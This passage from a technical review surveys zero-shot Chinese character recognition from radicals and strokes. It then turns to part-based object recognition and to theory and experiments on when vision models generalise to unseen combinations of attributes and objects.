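The other family of methods matches the image directly to descriptions, without captioning it first. CCR-CLIP, which Haiyang Yu and colleagues introduced in 2023, works like CLIP but replaces the English sentence with the character's description sequence. It picks the candidate whose description embedding is closest to the image embedding. If the model misreads a radical, the image's similarity to the right description falls, but that description can still be the closest.

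With this change, CCR-CLIP recognised 73.0% of images of unseen characters after training on 2,755 handwritten ones, compared with 37.9% for Chen and colleagues' method. Later versions mostly change how the model encodes the description or compares it with the image.

Hong and colleagues encode the description as a tree. Their encoder combines each layout only with the parts directly below it, and labels each part with its position, such as "left part of a left-right layout". In CCR-CLIP, each symbol in the sequence can draw on all the symbols before it, even those in other parts of the character. When Hong and colleagues trained on 500 characters, a version of their encoder that read the description as a sequence reached 15.6%. Restricting the connections to the tree raised this to 21.2%, and adding the position labels and a rule for unknown radicals raised it to 26.2%. On characters seen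 in training, sequences and trees worked about equally well, so the tree structure seems to help mainly with new combinations.

Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Chinese Character Recognition with Hierarchical Multi-Granularity Image-Text Aligning*, use radicals and strokes together. Their model, Hi-GITA, also compares each symbol in the description with separate regions of the image, whereas CCR-CLIP compares one vector for the whole description with one for the whole image. With 500 training characters, this finer comparison raised accuracy from 31.8% to 43.6%. Hi-GITA uses larger images than Hong and colleagues' model (128 × 128 pixels instead of 32 × 32), but the resolution alone probably makes little difference, because without the new components Hi-GITA scored 22.2%, almost the same as CCR-CLIP's 21.8%.

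Zhu and colleagues also measured how much layout helps to identify a character. When the model ignored the layout symbols, accuracy on unseen characters fell by 11 percentage points on average. When it used only the layout symbols, accuracy was 1.3%, as expected, because thousands of characters share a few layouts. The model uses the parts to narrow the choice to a few characters, and the layout to help decide between them.

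A further refinement gives more weight to rare radicals, because finding a common one such as 口 rules out few candidates. Luo, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Aware Structural Alignment for Zero-Shot Handwritten Chinese Character Recognition*, compute each radical's share *P* of all radical occurrences and scale the information about its position by −ln *P*. This factor is 2.3 for a radical that accounts for one occurrence in ten and 6.9 for one that accounts for one in a thousand. They report 55.0% on handwriting after training on 1,500 characters and describe this as the best result so far. But with the same number of training characters, Hong and colleagues had reported 62.3% and Zhu and colleagues 73.1%, so the claim can hold only if the tests differ.

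### Accuracy on handwriting, print and street signs

Most of these studies use tests that Chen and colleagues designed. In the handwriting test, the model trains on the first 500 to 2,755 of the 3,755 common characters and is tested on the last 1,000, written by different people. It can choose any of the 3,755 characters as its answer, so it can mistake an unseen character for a seen one, as in generalised zero-shot learning. The printed test uses 105 artistic fonts. The street test uses characters cropped from photographs, with up to 3,150 characters for training and 500 unseen ones for testing.

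The table gives the percentage accuracy on unseen characters after training on 500, 1,500 and the largest number of characters. DenseRAN is a 2018 captioning method similar to the radical analysis network, and CoLa learns its own parts.

| | handwritten | printed | street |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseRAN | 1.7 / 14.7 / 30.7 | 0.2 / 7.9 / 24.8 | 0.2 / 1.6 / 5.4 |
| Chen and colleagues (2021) | 5.6 / 22.9 / 37.9 | 7.0 / 48.4 / 65.4 | 1.5 / 4.3 / 8.6 |
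| Zeng and colleagues (2022) | 7.5 / 27.8 / 43.9 | 16.4 / 65.9 / 80.0 | – |
| CCR-CLIP (2023) | 21.8 / 55.9 / 73.0 | 23.7 / 60.7 / 76.4 | 3.6 / 9.5 / 24.9 |
| Hong and colleagues (2024) | 26.2 / 62.3 / 79.0 | – | 1.8 / 15.7 / 32.4 |
| Zhu and colleagues (2025) | 45.3 / 73.1 / 85.4 | 30.8 / 81.3 / 88.2 | 3.9 / 15.0 / 31.4 |
| CoLa (2025) | 68.6 / 79.2 / 82.7 | 78.1 / 90.3 / 92.7 | – |

Every method improves as the number of character classes in training grows. Going from 500 to 1,500 classes at least doubles accuracy on printed characters for every method except CoLa, and on handwritten characters for every method except CoLa and Hi-GITA. With more classes, each radical appears in more surroundings and sizes, and fewer radicals are missing from training.

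Street characters remain hard for every method, partly because the images are poor, but poor image quality affects the recognition of seen characters much less. When Hong and colleagues trained their model on all the characters in the test, it reached 97.9% accuracy on handwriting (people reach about 96.1%) and 87.8% on street characters. For unseen characters, its best figures were 79.0% and 32.4%. Accuracy was therefore lower on street characters than on handwriting by about 10 percentage points for seen characters and 47 for unseen ones. This is probably because a model can recognise a familiar character by its overall shape even when the details are blurred, but must identify the parts of an unseen one, and blur obscures small parts first.

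Cleaner images do not solve the problem either. Zeng and colleagues sharpened their street images with software and removed the blurriest. After training on 2,241 characters, their model still recognised only 11.3% of images of unseen characters.

### Why printed characters can score near 100%

Wang, Huang and Luo (2021), in *Hippocampus-heuristic Character Recognition Network for Zero-shot Learning in Chinese Character Recognition*, report that their network recognised 93.4% of 15,484 unseen printed characters after training on 500 characters, and 99.9% after training on 10,000.

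The test is much easier than the others for two reasons. All the test images are in Song, the same font used for training, so a radical looks almost the same wherever it appears, apart from its size and proportions. The network also has a clean picture of every candidate, including the unseen ones, in another plain font called Hei. It picks the candidate whose picture has features closest to those of the test image, so the task is closer to matching characters between two fonts than to recognising a character from a description.

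Even for printed characters, accuracy depends on the font. When the training and test characters were both in the more ornate Li font, accuracy was 56.1% after training on 500 characters and 98.1% after 10,000. Handwriting varies much more than printed fonts do, because each person writes a radical differently and neighbouring strokes run together. On a street sign, the model must also deal with shadows, slanted views and objects in front of the text.

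A picture of each class helps with handwriting too. Luo and colleagues report a score of 92.4% when their model has one sample image per class and 55.0% when it has none. The two figures may not come from the same test, but the large gap suggests that a single picture can help more than a full description of the parts. Scores from methods that use pictures of the unseen classes therefore aren't directly comparable with scores from methods that use only descriptions.

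### When a radical is new as well

If a character contains a radical that never appeared in training, recognising it by its radicals is extrapolation. To test this, Chen and colleagues counted how many of the 3,755 characters contain each radical. With a threshold of 50, they moved every character with a radical that occurs in fewer than 50 characters into the test set. A threshold of 10 holds back fewer radicals and leaves more characters for training. The table gives accuracy in percent at both thresholds.

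| | handwritten | printed | street |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseRAN | 0.2 / 0.7 | 0.1 / 1.2 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Chen and colleagues (2021) | 5.3 / 15.8 | 11.7 / 35.8 | 0.7 / 2.3 |
| Zeng and colleagues (2022) | 7.0 / 23.2 | 17.5 / 48.1 | – |
| CCR-CLIP (2023) | 11.2 / 16.0 | 11.9 / 21.3 | 1.0 / 4.2 |
| Hong and colleagues (2024) | 12.3 / 27.8 | – | 3.0 / 8.1 |
| Zhu and colleagues (2025) | 31.1 / 44.2 | 34.6 / 51.9 | 1.9 / 4.8 |
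| CoLa (2025) | 70.4 / 75.8 | 82.2 / 94.8 | – |

DenseRAN fails almost completely because it has no training examples of the radical it needs to output. Describing characters by their strokes makes the problem compositional again, since the five stroke types occur in all sorts of characters and a new radical is a new sequence of them. A zebra became recognisable in the same way when it was described as a striped animal shaped like a horse. Using strokes raises accuracy on handwriting from 0.7% to 15.8% at a threshold of 10, which is still too low for practical use. Stroke sequences are long, so errors accumulate, and the sequences do not record where the strokes are.

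A model can use strokes learned from one script to recognise characters in another. Chen and colleagues trained their model on printed Chinese, then gave it the stroke sequences of 577 Korean characters and tested it on them. It got 17.5% right, about a hundred times the rate expected from guessing. When they trained it on 80% of the Korean characters, it recognised 78.0% of the images of the remaining characters.

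Hong and colleagues' model does not use strokes, yet it does better than Chen and colleagues' on handwriting and street characters. It leaves unknown radicals out of each description and matches what remains. If a character has 木 on the left and an unknown radical on the right, the left half and the layout may be enough to narrow down the candidates, so the model can name the character without recognising the new radical.

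The same step raised Hong and colleagues' accuracy in the ordinary test with 2,755 training characters from 75.7% to 77.4%, which suggests that some test characters contained unknown radicals even there. The standard order of the 3,755 characters follows pronunciation, so the first 500 or 2,755 may not include every radical. The accuracies in the earlier table therefore cover both new combinations of known radicals and some characters with unknown radicals, particularly after training on only 500 characters.

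*CoLa* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that learns to divide characters into parts without a dictionary of radicals or strokes. It represents each image with three vectors, one per part. The model divides every region of the image among the three vectors in shares that add up to 1, so a region that belongs mostly to one part contributes little to the others. It updates each vector from its share of the regions, then recomputes the shares. After several rounds, the vectors usually cover different areas of the character. The model is trained to reproduce, from the three vectors together, the features that DINOv2, a large pretrained image model, computes for the character. It is also trained to keep the vectors close to those for printed images of the same character.

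The learned parts sometimes coincide with radicals, but in complicated characters one part often combines several radicals. Accuracy is about as high for unseen radicals as for unseen characters in general, which makes sense because the method doesn't rely on a list of radicals.

However, CoLa also needs pictures of the unseen classes. It compares the test image with the average of ten printed pictures of each candidate, so its lead over methods that use descriptions does not show how much the learned parts contribute. A better comparison is with DMN, an older method that also matches images to printed characters. In Shi and colleagues' test on characters from historical documents, CoLa reached 57.4% and DMN reached 31.9%. CoLa's lead is still large, although some of it may come from DINOv2. The pictures seem to matter less when there are more training characters. After training on 2,755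 handwritten characters, Hi-GITA scores 85.4% without any printed pictures of the candidates, while CoLa scores 82.7%.

### From characters to natural objects

Irving Biederman argued in *Recognition-by-Components* (1987) that people recognise ordinary objects in much the same way. In his theory, the visual system splits an object where its outline curves sharply inwards and identifies each piece as one of at most 36 simple solids, called geons, such as a block, a cone or a bent cylinder. Arrangement matters as it does in 杏 and 呆. For example, a cylinder with a curved handle is a cup if the handle is on its side and a bucket if the handle is on top. Biederman calculated that 36 geons could form about 75,000 objects with two parts and 154 million with three.

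In his experiments with line drawings, people could still name an object when he erased stretches of outline that the eye can fill in. They mostly failed when he erased a similar amount at the corners and joints, where the parts meet. This supports the idea that people use parts to recognise objects, but it doesn't give a computer a way to find those parts. Photographs rarely have such clean outlines, and many classes differ in ways that geons do not capture, such as horses and zebras, which have the same solids in the same places.

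Radicals have the advantage that people designed them to be combined, like the symbols on traffic signs. There is no agreed list of parts for natural objects, and the parts change shape with movement and viewpoint. A model must therefore learn the parts from data or from people who mark them in pictures.

Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum took the first route in *Human-Level Concept Learning Through Probabilistic Program Induction* (2015), though for handwriting rather than photographs. Their model represents a character as a small program for drawing it. The program picks short pen movements from a learned library, joins them into strokes, and specifies where each stroke starts relative to earlier ones, for example at the end of the previous stroke or partway along it. The model learned the library and the typical ways of joining strokes from recordings of people writing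 in 30 alphabets. Given one picture of a new character, the model searches for programs that could have drawn it, then estimates how likely those programs are to produce each of the other pictures.

In the main test, the model was given one example of a new character and had to find the same character among 20 from the same alphabet. It was wrong 3.3% of the time, compared with 4.5% for people and 13.5% for an ordinary deep network. The model needs no dictionary for the parts, but it does need one picture of each new class. It also depends on recordings of pen movements, and photographs of objects have no equivalent.

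In *Link the Head to the "Beak"* (2017), Mohamed Elhoseiny and colleagues trained a detector on pictures of birds in which people had marked parts such as the head, wings and tail. Their model then learned which words in Wikipedia articles go with the appearance of each part, so that it could recognise a new species from its article. The arrangement of parts is of little use here, because nearly all birds have the same parts in the same places. Species differ in how each part looks, so the model mainly has to combine parts with attributes, such as a red head with a forked tail.

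The model's accuracy on unseen species was about 37% when their close relatives were in the training set, but only about 10% when whole groups of related species were missing. It had learned to find heads and wings in both cases. The missing groups probably had kinds of beak or plumage that the training birds lacked, like a Chinese character with an unseen radical. Researchers could describe such a character using five types of stroke instead, but there is no similar set of basic units for describing a new beak.

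## When does theory guarantee generalisation to new combinations?

A model fails on a bird with a new kind of beak because its training data lacked that kind of beak. But a model can also fail on new combinations of attributes and objects it has already learned, as the low accuracy on unseen attribute-object pairs shows. Several groups have tried to prove what a model needs to label every new combination correctly. Most of their proofs rely on some form of addition. The simplest is linear factorisation, in which an embedding is the sum of one vector for each value, such as an attribute or object, in the combination.

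### Predicting an embedding by addition

Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, and each value contributes a fixed vector: (1, 0) for red, (3, 0) for blue, (0, 1) for square and (0, 4) for circle. The training images show red squares at (1, 1), blue squares at (3, 1) and red circles at (1, 4). These three give the position of the unseen blue circle:

$$z_{\text{blue circle}} = z_{\text{blue square}} + z_{\text{red circle}} - z_{\text{red square}} = (3,1) + (1,4) - (1,1) = (3,4)$$

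The result equals the vector for blue plus the vector for circle, as it should. Linear classifiers trained on the three seen combinations also classify the blue circle correctly. The best boundary between red and blue is halfway between them, where the first number is 2, and the best boundary between squares and circles is where the second number is 2.5.

Now suppose that blue looks different on a circle, as "old" looks different on a face. The embedding then includes an interaction term *v*, which belongs to the pair and not to either value alone:

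$$z = u_{\text{colour}} + u_{\text{shape}} + v_{\text{colour, shape}}$$

If the interaction for blue circles is (−1.5, 0), they lie at (1.5, 4). The arithmetic still predicts (3, 4), and the colour classifier labels them red because 1.5 is below 2. The three seen embeddings are unchanged, so nothing in the training data reveals the problem. With a weaker interaction of (−0.5, 0), blue circles would lie at (2.5, 4). Both classifiers would then label them correctly, even though the arithmetic would still be wrong. A model can therefore sometimes name a new combination correctly without exact linear factorisation.

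### How many combinations are enough

In 2025, Uselis and colleagues studied two concepts with *n* values each. They proved that if the embeddings are linearly factored, a training set with two combinations per value is enough to build a linear classifier that labels all the other combinations correctly. With 20 colours and 20 shapes, that means 40 combinations out of 400.

The proof assumes that the sum is exact for every image, that each seen combination has the same number of training images, and that other factors, such as position and background, vary in the same way within each combination. It also requires the vectors for the two concepts to span 2*n* − 1 dimensions together, which keeps colour and shape from using the same directions. If both lay along one line, with red and square at 1 and blue and circle at 2, then red circles and blue squares would both sum to 3, and no classifier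 could separate them. Uselis and colleagues concede that this independence can fail as the number of values grows.

The proof averages the embeddings of each seen combination, so that position and background cancel out. Each average gives an equation such as "red plus square equals this known vector". Solving the equations gives a vector for every value, and adding the two vectors for an unseen pair gives its embedding.

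The system of equations has more than one solution, because adding the same vector to every colour and subtracting it from every shape leaves all the sums unchanged. Uselis and colleagues are therefore not quite correct to describe the system as full rank, meaning that it has only one solution. The extra solutions are harmless because they give the same sums for unseen pairs.

A similar freedom does matter if the seen combinations fall into separate groups. In this grid, every value appears in two seen combinations:

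| | square | circle | triangle | star |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | seen | seen | unseen | unseen |
| blue | seen | seen | unseen | unseen |
| green | unseen | unseen | seen | seen |
| yellow | unseen | unseen | seen | seen |

Suppose each value is represented by one number, with red as 1, blue as 2, square as 3 and circle as 5. The sums for the upper block are 4 for red square, 6 for red circle, 5 for blue square and 7 for blue circle. Setting red to 2, blue to 3, square to 2 and circle to 4 gives the same four sums. If triangle is 2, the sum for red triangle is 3 under the first assignment and 4 under the second, and the training data don't determine which is right. The same ambiguity arises for a classifier, which could learn to tell red from green by colour or by shape, since all the red things in its training data are squares and circles.

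Two combinations per value are therefore not enough unless a chain of seen pairs also connects every value to every other. Uselis and colleagues' proof covers only a cyclic pattern that meets this condition, in which each colour is paired with one shape and the next. However, their algorithm for recovering the vectors requires only that each value appear in at least two combinations, which is also true of the two blocks. Adding pictures of red triangles would link the blocks and determine the other seven unseen pairs.

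Fewer combinations can be enough if they link the values. One complete row and one complete column of the grid make seven combinations, one fewer than the two blocks contain. If these are red things of every shape and squares of every colour, the yellow star equals yellow square plus red star minus red square, even though yellow and star each appear only once.

### Adding evidence instead of embeddings

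Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Risk Minimization*, extend the linking condition to any number of concepts. They write each combination as a list with one entry per concept value, which is 1 if the combination has it and 0 otherwise. A new combination is in the "discrete affine hull" of the seen ones if its list is a weighted sum of theirs, with weights that add up to 1 and may be negative. The blue circle is in this hull, with weights of 1, 1 and −1.

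No weighted sum of the seen combinations gives the red triangle in the two-block grid. Each seen combination has either one value from {red, blue} and one from {square, circle}, or none from either set, so the totals for the two sets are equal in any weighted sum. The red triangle has one value from {red, blue} and none from {square, circle}, so its totals are unequal.

Mahajan and colleagues do not assume additive embeddings. They assume that the probability of an image *x*, given its combination *z* of *m* values, has the form

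$$p(x \mid z) = \frac{1}{Z(z)} \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{m} E_i(x, z_i)\right)$$

Each energy $E_i$ measures how badly the image fits one value, and *Z* scales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. An image is likely only if it fits all the values reasonably well. One combination can produce many different images, and the energies can be almost any functions.

Under this assumption, a model that has learned the exact probabilities for the seen combinations also has them for every combination in the hull. Outside the hull, the seen combinations do not determine the answer. Mahajan and colleagues also calculate how many randomly chosen combinations are enough for the hull to contain everything. For *m* concepts with *d* values each, where *d* is sufficiently large,

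$$s \geq 2c\,(md + d \log d)$$

combinations are enough with a probability above 1 − 1/*c*. For four concepts with 20 values each and *c* = 10, the formula gives about 2,800 of the 160,000 combinations. A well-chosen set needs only 77, which is one starting combination plus every change of a single value. Real collections resemble neither case, because the combinations they lack are not missing at random.

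The method built on this theory starts with a classifier that scores each seen combination by adding one score per value and a correction for that combination. Mahajan and colleagues use the training images to calculate corrections for unseen combinations, because ordinary training would give those combinations a probability of zero. They then replace each combination's training frequency with the frequency expected in use, or with equal frequencies if nothing is known.

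The method was tested on Waterbirds, a dataset of waterbirds and landbirds on water and land backgrounds, with one of the four bird-and-background groups removed from training. Averaged over the four possible removals, accuracy on the worst group was 78.7%, compared with 43.0% for ordinary training and 75.5% for the best of the other methods. Adding up the scores without the calculated corrections gave only 55.7%.

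Waterbirds suits the assumption unusually well, because its makers pasted photographs of birds onto separate backgrounds, and a bird looks the same on either. An attribute that changes with the object is a harder case. Suppose the training set has dry dogs, dry cars and wet cars, but no wet dogs. The assumption then implies

$$p(x \mid \text{wet dog}) \propto p(x \mid \text{dry dog}) \cdot \frac{p(x \mid \text{wet car})}{p(x \mid \text{dry car})}$$

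For this to pick out a dog with clumped fur, a picture of one would have to be more probable as a "wet car" than as a "dry car". The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that every possible image has some probability under every combination, and that the classifier is correct on all of them. A real model cannot learn the ratio of those two probabilities, because pictures of cars contain almost no information about clumped fur.

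### What successful generalisation implies

The results so far assume additive structure and derive generalisation. In 2026, Uselis and colleagues proved a result in the opposite direction. They assume a fixed image encoder with linear classifiers on top, trained in the standard way, by gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss. This loss is high when the right label gets a low probability, and gradient descent repeatedly adjusts the classifiers' weights to reduce it. They ask what the embeddings must look like if the classifiers generalise from every valid training set.

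For this to count as compositional generalisation, they make three demands:

- Divisibility: for every combination, some region of the embedding space gets exactly those labels.
- Transferability: classifiers trained on any valid training set label every combination correctly.
- Stability: classifiers trained on any two valid training sets give the same probabilities for every image.

In the proof, each concept has two values. A valid training set for *k* concepts contains either one more than half of the combinations ($2^{k-1}+1$), or one combination plus the *k* others that differ from it in a single value. With two colours and two shapes, both rules allow any three of the four combinations.

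If all three demands hold, the embeddings must be linearly factored, and the changes for different concepts must be orthogonal (at right angles). The proof relies on the known result that, when a linear boundary can separate two classes, gradient descent moves towards the boundary with the widest gap, or margin, on either side.

If blue circles are missing from training, blue squares are the only blue examples, so they must lie at the edge of the gap. If blue squares are missing, the same applies to blue circles. Stability keeps the boundary in the same place in both cases, so blue squares and blue circles must get the same colour score. Red squares and red circles must also share a score, for the same reason. Changing the shape therefore never affects the colour score, so the change from square to circle is perpendicular to the colour classifier's weight vector.

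That weight vector points along the shortest line between the lone example and the examples of the other colour. Uselis and colleagues show that this line ends at the combination that differs from the lone example only in colour. Swapping red for blue therefore adds the same vector whatever the shape, and this vector is perpendicular to the one for changing shape.

Linearly factored embeddings do not guarantee generalisation to new combinations under standard training. In one example, red squares are at (0, 0), blue squares at (4, 0), red circles at (3, 6) and blue circles at (7, 6). The embeddings are linearly factored because changing red to blue always adds (4, 0) and changing square to circle always adds (3, 6), but the two changes are not at right angles. If blue circles are missing from training, the widest-gap boundary for colour is the line 2*x* − *y* = 4, which labels all four combinations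 correctly. If red circles are missing instead, the boundary is *x* = 2, and the model labels red circles blue because they lie at *x* = 3. Adding and subtracting the seen embeddings would still locate red circles correctly, so the training data contain the necessary information, but standard training does not use it.

In the earlier example, with blue circles at (3, 4), the two changes are at right angles, and the colour boundary stays at 2 whichever combination is missing. Uselis and colleagues also prove that, when each concept has two values, linear factorisation with changes at right angles is enough for generalisation under standard training.

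### How strong the stability demand is

Stability requires classifiers trained on different training sets to give each image the same probabilities, not just the same answer. It fails if a different training set lowers the probability of "blue" for one image from 90% to 89%. The proof uses a stronger version, in which two classifiers agree at every point of the embedding space, including points where no image lies, so their weights must be identical. Real training does not achieve this even on fixed data. When the classes are separable, the weights settle on a direction but keep growing in length, so stopping later gives more confident probabilities. Uselis and colleagues call stability an idealisation.

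The conclusion that embeddings must factorise linearly depends heavily on stability. In the earlier weak-interaction example, blue circles are at (2.5, 4). When each of the four combinations is left out in turn, standard training still gives classifiers that label all four correctly, so divisibility and transferability hold. But stability fails, because the colour boundary is at 2 when blue circles are missing and at 1.75 when blue squares are missing. The embeddings are not additive, so a model can classify every combination correctly without linear factorisation.

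The theorem describes an ideal structure that real models may approach, and pretrained models such as CLIP have it only in part. It does not establish how much interaction is tolerable when the classifiers are only roughly stable, which a developer would need to know. It also treats the encoder as fixed, although in practice the encoder learns from a particular dataset.

Uselis and colleagues' limit on the size of embeddings needs no stability, only linear classifiers that are correct on all combinations. An embedding must then have at least as many dimensions as there are concepts:

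$$d \geq k$$

For linear classifiers to recognise every combination of concepts, the embedding needs at least as many dimensions as there are concepts. With one dimension and two concepts, each classifier divides a line at one point. Two points divide the line into three pieces, but two colours and two shapes make four combinations. The number of values per concept doesn't change this minimum, because 20 sizes can be placed in order along a single line. Linear classifiers can therefore recognise at most 768 freely combining concepts from an embedding of 768 numbers. Some training methods need more dimensions than the minimum. In experiments on synthetic data, training with a separate yes-or-no loss for each value typically needed about twice as many dimensions as concepts.

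### Tasks that addition cannot solve

Samuel Lippl and Kimberly Stachenfeld's *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?* (2024) analyses which tasks a linear classifier can solve if the embeddings are already compositional, meaning that the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many components they share. It is called a "kernel theory" because a function that measures such similarity is a kernel. According to Uselis and colleagues' summary of the result, these models can compute only "conjunction-wise additive" functions, which are sums of contributions from single components and from groups of components.

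The model has no learned contribution for a new pair as a whole, so it must add the contributions of the pair's parts. This works for naming a colour or a shape, but fails for a rule such as "answer 1 if the object is blue or a circle, but not both". The right answers are 0 for a red square, 1 for a blue square and 1 for a red circle, so addition predicts 1 + 1 − 0 = 2 for a blue circle, although the right answer is 0. Embeddings that let a model recognise new combinations may therefore be unsuitable for other questions about the same pictures.

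Real images violate the assumption that similarity depends only on the number of shared components. An orange car shares only the component "car" with a red car and with a blue car, but it looks more like the red one. Likewise, a wet dog shares only "wet" with a wet cat and with a wet car, but it may look more like the cat.

### Assumptions about how images are made

Other theorems start from the process that produces an image. Wiedemer and colleagues' 2023 paper, which introduced compositional support, assumes that rendering is differentiable, so small changes to a component change the pixels smoothly. It also assumes that the model has the correct rule for combining components built in. Nobody can write down the whole rule for photographs, and a pixel at the edge of an object can switch abruptly from one surface to another.

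*Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning*, by Wiedemer and others, studies models that represent an image as a set of "slots", ideally one per object. A decoder network turns the slots back into an image by drawing each one separately and adding the results. Mahajan and colleagues object that such additive decoders allow only one image per combination and little interaction between its parts.

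Occlusion, where one object hides part of another, is an interaction that addition cannot reproduce. Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 0.9 when it shows snow, 0.6 when it shows sand and 0.1 when a penguin covers it. Given pictures of bare snow, bare sand and a penguin on snow, addition predicts a brightness of 0.1 + 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.2 for that pixel when the penguin stands on sand. The true value is 0.1, because the penguin hides whatever is behind it.

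Brady, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?*, allow some interaction. They assume that an image *f* depends on the slots $z_1, \dots, z_K$ through

$$f(z) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} f^k(z_k) + \sum_{|\alpha| \leq n} c_\alpha z^\alpha$$

The first sum draws each slot separately, and the second is a polynomial that can mix numbers from different slots. A higher limit *n* allows more complicated interactions. The polynomial can approximate some effects of an object on its background, but because its degree is limited, it cannot exactly reproduce a sharp outline that moves across the picture.

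### The argument for generative models

Brady and colleagues use this assumption to compare two ways of recognising an image. A generative model learns a decoder and then searches for the slots that would produce the image. A non-generative model, such as an ordinary classifier or CLIP, uses an encoder to map the image directly to a representation.

The decoder is easier to constrain. In the purely additive case, the effect of changing the animal must not depend on the background:

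$$\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial z_{\text{animal}} \, \partial z_{\text{background}}} = 0$$

Developers can guarantee generalisation to new combinations by having the decoder draw the two slots separately and add the results, because an unseen combination is only a new pairing of slot contents that the model has already learned.

No equally simple rule exists for an encoder. Real images occupy a thin surface within the space of all pixel values, and the matching constraint applies only along that surface. Developers do not know the surface's shape where they have no training images, so they cannot impose the constraint there. Brady and colleagues prove that the first and second derivatives of a correct encoder at a given point can be almost anything once the number of pixel values in an image is at least the cube of the number of values in its slots (1,000 pixel values for ten slot values).

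Their paper first circulated as *Generation Is Required for Data-Efficient Perception*. The version published in 2026 turns the title into a question and makes a weaker claim, that encoders can generalise in principle but are much harder to equip with the right structure. The proof rules out a simple, general constraint on encoders but leaves open whether an encoder can learn the right behaviour from enough data.

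The experiments support the weaker claim. Brady and colleagues used computer-generated scenes with 32 animals and ten backgrounds, and counted an answer as correct only if every label was right. Encoders trained from scratch were almost perfect on combinations of animal and background they had seen. On unseen combinations, encoders trained with labels got almost nothing right, and one trained without labels got 7.9% right. Encoders pretrained on large image collections did much better.

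On unseen pairs of animals that never overlapped in the image, the encoders trained from scratch scored 95.9% to 99.9%. This fits the theory, because without overlap each pixel depends on only one slot, and the structure an encoder needs is simpler. Occlusion and similar interactions therefore seem to be a large part of why encoders fail.

Brady and colleagues use a decoder to recognise new combinations by searching for slots whose decoded image matches the input, starting from the encoder's guess and adjusting the slots step by step. They also use "replay", in which the decoder generates images from new mixtures of familiar slots and the encoder trains on them. Replay greatly improved accuracy on unseen combinations of animal and background, and the search improved it further, both without additional real images. But decoders with fewer built-in constraints generalised too, so the gains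 may come partly from decoding itself rather than the exact structure in the theorem.

The theorem also covers only new combinations of slots, not new combinations within a slot. If training shows wet dogs on grass and dry dogs on sand, a wet dog on sand combines a known animal slot with a known background slot. If training shows only dry dogs and wet cars, a wet dog needs new content inside a single slot, and the theorem allows almost any function for drawing that slot. When Brady and colleagues tested unseen combinations of animal and texture, they could not use replay because texture had no slot of its own. The search still raised accuracy, but the theorem does not guarantee generalisation in such cases, which include most of the attribute-object pairs that researchers test.

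## What training data make a model generalise to new combinations?

In the theorems on linear factorisation, the embeddings are already well arranged before a classifier sees any combination. A network that starts from random weights must learn such embeddings from the same incomplete data. To find out what data it needs, researchers build image collections with known values for every factor. They train a network on chosen combinations and test it on the others.

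### Controlling the combinations

In 2025, Uselis and colleagues described each such test by two numbers, *n* and *k*. Two concepts take *n* values each, and each value appears in training with *k* partners from the other concept. The training set therefore contains *nk* of the *n*² combinations, and the combination coverage is *k*/*n*. With three colours, three digits and two partners for each value, the grid looks like this:

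| | 0 | 3 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | seen | seen | unseen |
| green | unseen | seen | seen |
| blue | seen | unseen | seen |

Every row and column has the same number of seen cells, so all values are equally common. Each seen cell holds many images that differ in other ways, such as position and rotation. For instance, with *n* = 4 and *k* = 2, 8 positions and 12 rotations give 768 images across the eight seen cells.

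The main tests use coloured handwritten digits (Colored-MNIST), computer-drawn rooms with a single object (Shapes3D), hearts of varying size and orientation (dSprites), abstract outlines (FSprites) and rendered animals against different backgrounds (PUG). The network is usually ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, with one linear classifier per concept.

A network's accuracy changes from one pass through the training data to the next. Uselis and colleagues kept the version that scored highest on the test combinations, because they wanted to measure the best the networks could do. This favours the networks, and a developer could not do it without labelled images of the unseen combinations, which a developer does not have. The networks' failures are therefore more convincing than their successes, which a developer might not be able to reproduce.

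### Accuracy on the missing combinations

When each concept had three values and each value appeared in training with two values of the other concept, the networks identified both concepts almost perfectly on seen combinations. On unseen combinations, accuracy fell steeply for at least one concept in each dataset. Digit accuracy on Colored-MNIST dropped by about 78%, to well below the one in three expected from guessing.

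A score below chance suggests that the network learned something misleading. In the grid above, the red training images show a 0 or a 3, never a 6. Colour is easier to detect than the shape of a handwritten digit, so a network can use red as evidence against 6. This does no harm on combinations seen in training, but it makes the network more likely to label a red 6 as a 0 or a 3.

Accuracy on the other concept usually fell much less, by only 3% for orientation in FSprites and 17% for object colour in Shapes3D. Averaging accuracy over the two concepts can therefore hide a failure. For example, a network that classifies every colour correctly but only 22% of digits averages 61%.

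The six seen cells connect every colour to every digit, so by the two-combination theorem they would be enough if the embeddings were linearly factored. The networks still failed, so the embeddings they learned must not have been linearly factored.

### More images or more combinations

Uselis and colleagues tested whether networks fail on unseen combinations because they have seen too few images. Using three values and one partner each, they increased the number of training images of the same combinations from 7,500 to 30,000 on Shapes3D and Colored-MNIST, and used up to 120,000 on dSprites and FSprites. Accuracy on unseen combinations remained 60% to 80% lower than on seen ones.

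But this result was almost inevitable. With one partner per value, every red digit might be a 0, every green one a 3 and every blue one a 6. This leaves the same ambiguity between colour and shape as the earlier grid with two separate blocks, and adding more red 0s would not resolve it. The result confirms that more data cannot replace missing information, but leaves open whether more data helps when the information is present.

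Uselis and colleagues repeated the test in a smaller experiment on MPI3D, a collection of photographs of real objects, pairing each value with two values of the other concept. The seen combinations then connect all the values, so the data could in principle separate colour from shape. Adding more images still did not improve performance on unseen combinations. This experiment covers only one dataset, with three values per concept, but it supports their claim better than the larger experiment does.

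The effect of coverage is clearer because they could vary it while keeping the number of images fixed. With 60,000 images of coloured digits, ResNet-50 scored 66.0% on unseen combinations when training covered 40% of the grid, and 95.1% when it covered 80%. A vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and relates them to one another, went from 71.0% to 94.5%. (Uselis and colleagues write that the transformer never outperformed ResNet-50 on unseen combinations, but at 40% coverage their own figures show that it did.)

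High coverage was not always enough for models to generalise to new combinations. On FSprites, where training paired each value with 13 of 14 partners, ResNet-50 reached 80.1% and the transformer 66.0%. A transformer trained on twice as many images scored 57.3%, although the two transformer runs may have differed in other ways.

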